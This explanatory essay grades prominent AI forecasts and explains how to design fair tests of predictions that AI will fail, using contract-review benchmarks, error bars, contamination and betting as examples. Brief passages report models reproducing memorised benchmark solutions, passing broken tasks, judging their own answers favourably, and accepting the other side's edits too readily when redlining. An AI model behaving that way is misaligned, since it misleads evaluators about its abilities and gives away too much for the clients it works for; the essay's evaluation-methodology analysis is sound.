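Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter that attacks the AI industry. For *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu threw out predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could test, or that were close to tautologies, such as Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money.

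Leaving out tautologies makes sense because including them can make a poor record look excellent. Ten confident misses have an average Brier penalty of nearly 1, but adding 90 statements that were almost certain to come true lowers the average to about 0.1.

Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong about roughly everything. The table lists some of Zitron's claims, two of them as quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026).

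| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Its revenue grew 22% in 2025 |
| Google's target of 500 million Gemini users is absurd | Gemini reached 750 million |
| The programming company Cursor couldn't plausibly sell for $10 billion | It sold for $60 billion |
| The AI bubble will pop by the second quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue passed $100 billion by July |

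According to a Hacker News commenter, simianwords, Zitron also wrote in 2024 that he saw "no signs" that transformers could do significantly more than they already did. Reasoning models, which still use transformers, came out soon afterwards.

The grading has weaknesses. Luu worked alone, wrote the post after four hours' sleep, and expects it to contain several errors. Luu chose Zitron after seeing a screenshot of a post that mocked Zitron's record, so the choice wasn't random. Heer's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* criticises the media for repeatedly giving Zitron the role of AI sceptic when more careful critics are available. If confident claims attract the largest audiences, the best-known sceptics will have worse records than sceptics in general. The same applies to optimists. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86%, but Luu graded the same predictions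 and got 7%.

Some of Zitron's financial warnings may still come true. Tsai quotes a reader who thinks Zitron is right that OpenAI and Anthropic may never earn enough to pay for their commitments, partly because customers will move to cheaper open-weight models. That could happen even if the models keep getting better, so it would be weak evidence about the limits of AI.

### The pace of AI 2027

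The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes how AI might automate programming and then AI research by the end of 2027. Many critics dismissed this timeline as far too fast, and comparing the scenario with actual events shows whether they were right.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had both helped write the AI 2027 scenario, compared its numerical predictions with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). For each measure, they estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The combined result was about 0.65, and they later added that data up to July suggested about 0.75. Progress that the scenario fits into a year would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 months at the second.

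The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The average also depends on how it is calculated. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 0.75 even in February, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse measure.

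In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. They had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the increase may come from dropping the disappointing SWE-bench result. They also listed two clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects, and a survey showed no increase in how much the public cared about AI.

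Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing to calculate that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up was under 4%. The 1.7 estimate is uncertain because METR gave a wide range for the total speed-up.

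So far, the critics have been right that the scenario was too fast on most measures, but it was much closer than they expected.

### Optimistic forecasts that failed or came late

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers 11 prominent forecasts, most of them optimistic. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked only one as a hit, Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Five is too few for a useful success rate, and whether the other four count as misses depends heavily on their wording.

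In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Hinton's advice was clearly bad, but his prediction was about how well AI would do radiologists' work, and AI Forecast Ledger graded him on whether AI had displaced them. He later told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, so a program could read scans better than they do without replacing them.

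Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, not the technicians who operate the scanners, so a shortage of technicians isn't evidence against it. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, nonetheless connects the forecast with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't specify whose code. In October he said that this was already true within Anthropic and some of its customers. The forecast failed for programmers as a whole, but for leading AI laboratories it was at worst late, because AI now writes most of their code.

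Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. Nobody had agreed on a test, but any reasonable one would have to include ordinary work, and even the models of late 2026 fall short of humans at that. Because Musk said "probably", one miss doesn't show how good his judgement is.

The fourth miss is Sam Altman's statement that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. *AI 2027* more modestly predicted that agents for everyday tasks would appear that year but struggle to attract many users, while coding agents would begin to change programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked this prediction as largely correct.

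### Weaknesses that remain

Models still make false statements, though less often than before. Brooks describes how ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for using nonexistent functions in Apple's software. In 2026, Luu had ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5 check a draft of the post on Zitron, and both found real mistakes. A year earlier, Luu had found such checks nearly useless. But ChatGPT also reported errors where there were none, and it had misread some of Zitron's posts when it made the list. One user's experience doesn't establish an error rate, and neither do the mathematical proofs about hallucination.

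Language models are still more reliable at some tasks than others. Models that do extremely well on hard mathematics fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks of the standard it expects of an employee.

Models still don't learn on the job as people do. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, as Sutton and Javed complain. One of Brooks's open predictions is that, before 2030, no AI system will match a mouse in having an "ongoing existence", in which one day is not a repeat of another. Scaffolds already let a model keep notes and read them the next day, which may be enough for some jobs but isn't the same as acquiring a skill through practice.

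The evidence is clearest for physical work. Brooks observed in January 2026 that humanoid robots ran out of battery within minutes, couldn't get up after a fall and weren't safe to stand near when they walked. Companies' plans for using them in homes all involved a person controlling the robot remotely. By mid-2026 he had still seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could find its way around almost any American home. Even the small robots that deliver food need at least three people for each delivery, with one to load the robot, one to unload it and a remote operator in case of trouble. Brooks knows the subject well because he founded a company that put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, but he also has a financial interest in it, since his current company sells wheeled robots to warehouses and factories.

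AI's effects on GDP and employment also remain small, as Todd notes. This is partly because AI companies' sales are small relative to the economy. Annual revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3% of a US economy of more than $30 trillion. Customers may gain much more than they pay, and building data centres adds to GDP directly, but language models would have to be used much more widely to change the national figures much.

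### Do the claims that held differ in kind?

One popular explanation is that AI overcomes a limit quickly when success is easy to check. This fits mathematics and programming well, but not robotics.

| Prediction | State in late 2026 | Is success easy to check? | Is practice cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI won't solve a famous open mathematics problem for decades | Overturned | Yes | Yes |
| AI needs 10 to 15 years to match the best forecasters | Probably overturned | Yes, after a wait | Yes, on past events |
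| No robots deliver packages into homes before 2028 | Holding | Yes | No |
| No robots give elderly people varied physical help before 2028 | Holding | Partly | No |
| No large effect on GDP by 2026 | Held | Slowly | No |

It is easy to check whether a robot has delivered a package inside the front door, but the robot has to practice in real time, on real steps, and may break something. A model can attempt thousands of proofs in an afternoon, and a wrong one harms nobody. Fast, low-risk practice therefore seems to matter as much as easy checking. Specialist models' lead on biological sequences may have a similar cause, because each measurement requires an experiment.

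Five examples can't establish the pattern, and other explanations are possible. Brooks blames the lack of care robots partly on too little research funding, which governments could increase. He also thinks that humanoid robot companies are collecting the wrong data. If he is right, better data could produce fast progress even if practice still took as many resources as it does now.

It also matters whether a prediction is about what AI can do or about what people will do with it. Brooks says that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economy-wide change move at very different speeds, and that people often confuse them. Hinton's mistake about radiologists was of this kind, as were many of the errors in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Nardo notes that it correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into models that write notes to themselves and then into agents,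 but wrongly predicted a huge increase in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines.

But some changes outside the laboratory happen quickly. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. A company can buy access to a better model the day it comes out, without building a robot or changing how a hospital works. Predictions of slow adoption are more likely to hold where customers would have to do either.

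## How can a prediction of failure be tested?

To test a prediction of failure, both sides must agree beforehand on what would count as success. The test must also be large and fair enough to distinguish a real limit from bad luck or poor design. Contract review is a useful example because several companies have published tests of it whose weaknesses show what to avoid.

### From "never" to a forecast

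Suppose a lawyer says, "Language models will never do expert contract review." Contract review includes several jobs. One is scrubbing, the last check of an agreement for mistakes such as misused defined terms or wrong cross-references. On *ContractScrub*, a benchmark of contracts prepared by experienced lawyers, only one leading model found more than 60% of the errors, averaged over the types of error. Another job is redlining, which means editing the other side's draft during a negotiation. On RedlineBench, a test published by the AI data company micro1, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 50.5% against criteria written by attorneys. A model could be excellent at scrubbing and still give away too much in a negotiation, so the lawyer has to specify which job the prediction is about before it can be tested.

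Here is one way to complete the forecast. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the forecast | Choice |
|---|---|
| Task | Review a commercial contract for one side, mark every clause that breaks the client's written policy, and propose new wording |
| Sample | 200 contracts, picked at random from those that ten companies receive in the first half of 2028 |
| Systems | Any system on sale by the end of 2027 in which a language model does the legal reasoning, including fine-tuned models and scaffolds, with no human help |
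| Tools and budget | The same documents and legal databases that the lawyers get, and up to $50 and one hour per contract |
| Human baseline | 20 lawyers with at least five years of contract work, who each review ten of the same contracts |
| Pass mark | Acceptable work on 60% of the contracts |
| Date | 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | Three outside lawyers vote on each review without knowing who wrote it, and a named arbiter settles disputes |
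| Probability | 75% that no system passes |

The lawyer's "never" has to become "not by 2028" because nobody can wait forever for a result. The lawyer may object to the change, but someone who really believes "never" can give the probabilities that models will still fail in 2028, 2032 and 2040, and these should barely drop from one date to the next.

Critics and defenders should agree on which systems a prediction covers before they see any scores. *Thomson* (2026) reports that extra training for professional work raised a model's score on ContractScrub from 40.9 to 56.3. If the pass mark had been 50, a forecast that language models would fail would have been correct only if a model with extra legal training did not count as a language model.

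The pass mark must also reflect how well experts perform. If experienced lawyers produce acceptable work on 85% of the contracts, a system that does so on 60% is not reviewing them at an expert level. Before any AI system takes the test, the organisers could run a small pilot with lawyers and set the mark from its results.

Anyone testing a prediction of failure should also work out what a trivial strategy would score. A program that approved every clause would do well on a test where most clauses were harmless. On RedlineBench, models met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting the other side's edit, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting one. All four models scored above 80% on closing the deal, which micro1 attributes largely to this tendency to agree.

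### How many contracts?

A score on 200 contracts is an estimate of how the system would do on all contracts of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formula. If a system passes a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 60% on 200 tasks has a margin of error of 6.8 percentage points. If a system scores 64%, the margin is slightly smaller, and the interval runs from about 57% to 71%. The true rate could easily be 58%, so the result doesn't settle a claim that models will stay below 60%.

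The table shows the effect of a larger sample. The third column gives the lowest score at which the whole interval lies above 60%. The last column gives the chance that a system with a true rate of 64% would reach that score.

| Tasks | Margin at a score of 60% | Score needed | Chance of reaching it with a true rate of 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 points | 74% | 9% |
| 200 | 6.8 points | 67% | 21% |
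| 600 | 3.9 points | 64% | 52% |
| 1,200 | 2.8 points | 62.8% | 82% |

With 600 contracts, a score of 64% is just enough. But a system whose true rate is 64% would score below that about half the time, so a reliable test of such a small difference needs about 1,200 contracts. In one vendor's test, described below, an attorney took about ten hours to review 19 contracts. At that speed, a lawyer would need more than 600 hours to review 1,200, not counting grading. Testing for a large difference takes far fewer contracts. If the true rate were 75%, 200 would nearly always be enough.

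The two sides have to decide whether they are forecasting the score or the underlying ability. If they bet on the score, they can agree that 60% on the day wins and accept some luck. A test of ability should allow an inconclusive result. The organisers must also fix the number of contracts in advance, because adding contracts until the whole interval is above 60% will too often produce a pass by chance.

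The formula holds only if the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks were ten questions about each of 20 contracts, one confusing contract could cause ten wrong answers. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test and only 10% larger on another. A threefold increase would widen the margin from 7 points to 20. Running the system several times on each contract helps less than adding contracts, because it reduces only the randomness in the system's answers, not the chance variation in which contracts were selected.

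The formula fails for very small tests. A system that passes ten tasks out of ten gets a margin of error of zero, as if success were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for small samples, including the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 72% to 100%.

Comparing a system with lawyers adds a second source of error, because the lawyers' score is also an estimate. If both score about 60% on separate sets of 200 contracts, the margin of error on the difference between them is 9.6 points. If they review the same contracts, hard contracts lower both scores, and a correlation of 0.5 between their results reduces the margin to 6.8 points.

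A claim that "no system" will pass depends on the best score, which is partly luck, as it was on LiveCodeBench Pro. If 20 systems each had a true rate of 55% and their results were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one scored 60% or more on 200 contracts. Real systems tend to fail on the same contracts, which lowers that chance, but the organisers should still retest the winner on new contracts. Small gaps in a ranking may also be due to luck. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

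### Contamination and wrong answer keys

*CUAD* (2021) contains 510 contracts with more than 13,000 labelled clauses. It is no longer a good test of contract review because it has been public for five years, and models may have been trained on it.

The clearest recent evidence of contamination comes from a coding benchmark. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task given only the task's ID number.

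The sample in the table avoids this because companies receive the contracts after the systems are on sale. But systems may also do worse on new material because their knowledge is out of date. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the *LiveClin* questions from recent medical case reports. GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of cases right when the reports dated from before its knowledge cutoff, and nearly ten percentage points fewer when they came later. The researchers attribute the drop to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but its size alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The organisers of a contract test could reduce the effect of outdated knowledge by giving every system and lawyer the current law.

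Mistakes in how a benchmark grades answers can make a good system look bad. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because its o3 model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the problem description. At least 16% of the whole benchmark was therefore faulty, which nobody could have known from the scores alone.

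OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%. If both figures are right, the top-scoring model passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Broken tasks can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, for instance when their tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

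The remedy is to have several experts try the tasks and challenge the answer key before the test, without knowing which system would benefit. In law, some disagreement will remain. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) used the majority view of senior lawyers as the correct answers for ten contracts. The senior lawyers agreed with each other less than the junior lawyers did, and outsourced reviewers agreed perfectly, so more agreement evidently does not mean more expertise. Where good lawyers differ, it is fairer to ask graders whether a review is acceptable than whether it matches a key.

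### Elicitation and human baselines

A capable model can get a low score if the tester wants it to fail or doesn't try very hard. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) compares the company's product with general models from firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 21 contract guidelines, and the product came first on all of them. But the general models had to check a contract against all the guidelines in one pass, while LegalOn's product, which runs on the same kind of models, made about 21 separate checks. LegalOn says that most in-house legal teams use a single pass, so the comparison is relevant to customers who would do the same. It can't show that the general models lack the ability, because they weren't tested on one guideline at a time.

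In a fair test, people who want a system to succeed should set it up, within a budget both sides have accepted. They should be able to practise on sample contracts but not on the real ones.

Weak human baselines distort the comparison in the same way. Leong's *Independent benchmark study* describes a test for the contract software company Ivo, in which three lawyers scored redlines of 19 contracts without knowing who had made them. A practising attorney averaged 4.56, Ivo's product 4.52 and Anthropic's Claude for Word 3.50. Leong concludes that Ivo's product was nearly indistinguishable from an accomplished lawyer.

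These scores were out of ten, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026). The attorney scored below five, so either the attorney did poor work or the judges were very strict. We can't tell which, because the test included only one attorney. Another attorney might have scored 6, which would make Ivo's product look far from human level. The two AI systems also received the client's policy in different ways, Ivo's product through its settings and Claude in a prompt.

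Experts often reject each other's work, and a baseline should measure how often. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a test in which four maintainers of open-source software judged code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which the projects had adopted years earlier. An AI system whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would therefore be half as successful as people. This baseline is rough because it uses only 47 human changes, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

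For contracts, the baseline should come from many lawyers who regularly do this kind of work, with normal time and pay, and their reviews should be mixed in with the AI's. Attorneys wrote RedlineBench's criteria, but it has no such baseline, so nobody knows whether a score of 50.5% is far below a good lawyer's or close to it.

### Who grades the answers and who picks the questions?

Language models are cheap graders, but they can favour their own answers, as GPT-5.5 did in the study by Feng and colleagues. Its rankings of the systems had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians' rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse. The correlation was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Combining the models into a jury gave −0.07, so a jury doesn't necessarily cancel out its members' biases.

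These correlations involve only four systems, so swapping a few places in the rankings would change them a lot. They are still a reason for caution about RedlineBench, where three models judge by majority vote, and about LegalOn's test, where one model judges. LegalOn sensibly used a judge that was not one of the tested models, gave it each pair of answers in both orders, and had lawyers check a sample of its decisions. Reversing the order removes the effect of a preference for whichever answer comes first, but not of a preference for a certain style.

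Human graders should decide a dispute about expert work. If that costs too much, they can grade a random sample and a model can grade the rest, but only if the model agrees with the human graders about as often as they agree with each other.

Vendors can also win by choosing the questions, even if every answer is graded honestly. LegalOn picked 21 guidelines that need exact checking, which is what its product does. Vals AI, which tests AI products, took a better approach in a study published in February 2025. Eight law firms contributed questions and documents, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that lawyers beat the AI tools on redlining, with a score of 79.7%, while the tools did better on tasks such as finding information in documents.

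But vendors could choose which tasks to enter, and the vendor of Lexis+ AI withdrew it from every task except legal research. If vendors tend to withdraw weak products, the remaining scores make AI look better than it is. Vendors should have to commit before they see any results, and the organisers should name any that withdraw.

### Bets, prediction platforms and adversarial collaboration

A public bet gives both sides a reason to read the terms carefully and lets observers see who was wrong. In some bets, such as Caplan's, the sceptic also marks the test.

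One disagreement about AI had a clear outcome because the two sides used a test that somebody else ran. In late 2021, the researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, and they looked for an event whose probability they disagreed about. They chose AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Christiano put below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. The olympiad had new problems, a fixed date, a human standard and its own graders, who gave Google's system a gold-medal score in July 2025.

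Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he thought the event only about twice as likely as Christiano did, so the result is modest evidence for his overall view of AI. The wording of the question also mattered. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance to AI solving the contest's hardest problem, usually the sixth. In 2025, Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, so Christiano would have been right on that version of the question.

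In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander made a bet with a reader called Vitor, who doubted that image generators would soon be able to put several objects in the right relation to each other. They agreed on five prompts, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model got three of the five right, with ten attempts at each.

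Three months later, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had won him the bet. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected to the substitution and to details of the pictures, and professional data labellers who looked at the images sided against him. He withdrew the claim. In 2025, a newer generator from OpenAI produced the scenes, and he declared victory again. The bet's terms fixed the prompts, the number of attempts and the date, but people argued about whether a changed prompt counted and who decided whether a picture was right.

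Prediction platforms publish resolution criteria for each question and name who applies them. They also need a rule for questions that stop making sense. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, respondents gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its framework, and the organisers had to void the question. The best score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld also changed after publication, from 66.3% to 72.6%. A forecast should include the source and date that will be used to resolve it, and a rule for what happens if the source disappears.

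Adversarial collaboration requires more of the opponents, who design a study together, agree in advance on what each possible result would mean, and publish it jointly. This should stop the losing side from objecting to the method afterwards, and it would suit the dispute over OpenEvidence. The two clinical research teams could draw questions from both products, agree on the measures and have graders from both sides score the same answers. Feng and colleagues write that they couldn't explain the disagreement because the other team's questions weren't yet public.

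The method works only if the opponents can find a test that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about an AI catastrophe and people sceptical of one, and reported in 2024 that weeks of discussion had barely changed either group's views. Much of their disagreement was about the distant future, and few questions that could be answered soon had much bearing on it. Such a test should be easier to find for contract review, since a result can arrive within months.

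### What does a result show?

Passing a benchmark refutes only a claim about that benchmark. Refuting a claim about a profession takes more evidence, because a benchmark leaves out part of the job.

METR's study measured how much SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests miss. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by AI systems from 2024 and 2025, nearly all of which had passed those tests. After allowing for how often the maintainers rejected human work, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes had bugs or broke other code, and others were just badly written. METR doesn't treat this as a lasting limit, since the systems had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which a human programmer would do. Newer models may also do better.

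A test in law can also differ from the work lawyers do. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers without knowing their source. They preferred the AI's answers in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can't explain contract law well, but it is little evidence about contract review, where nobody asks a clear question and the reviewer has to notice what is missing from a long document.

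A trial of people doing their work comes closer to testing a prediction of failure. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI assistant for reviewing debt-collection cases in which the court may rule against someone who never responded. Reviewers with the assistant were faster and more accurate. The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment on 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Two uses of AI on the same task can have different effects, which a test of the model by itself wouldn't reveal. But a trial of assistance can't show that the AI could do the work alone.

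A field trial of the lawyer's claim could randomly assign a company's incoming contracts to a lawyer, an AI system, or a lawyer with an AI system. The company would record the time and money spent, the length of each negotiation, and the number of mistakes found in a later audit. Some mistakes would surface only in lawsuits years later, so the trial would miss part of what clients pay for. If every system failed, the result would apply only to the systems, budget and contracts in the trial. The lawyer could fairly say that the forecast for 2028 had come true, but would need a further argument to show that AI systems will never succeed.
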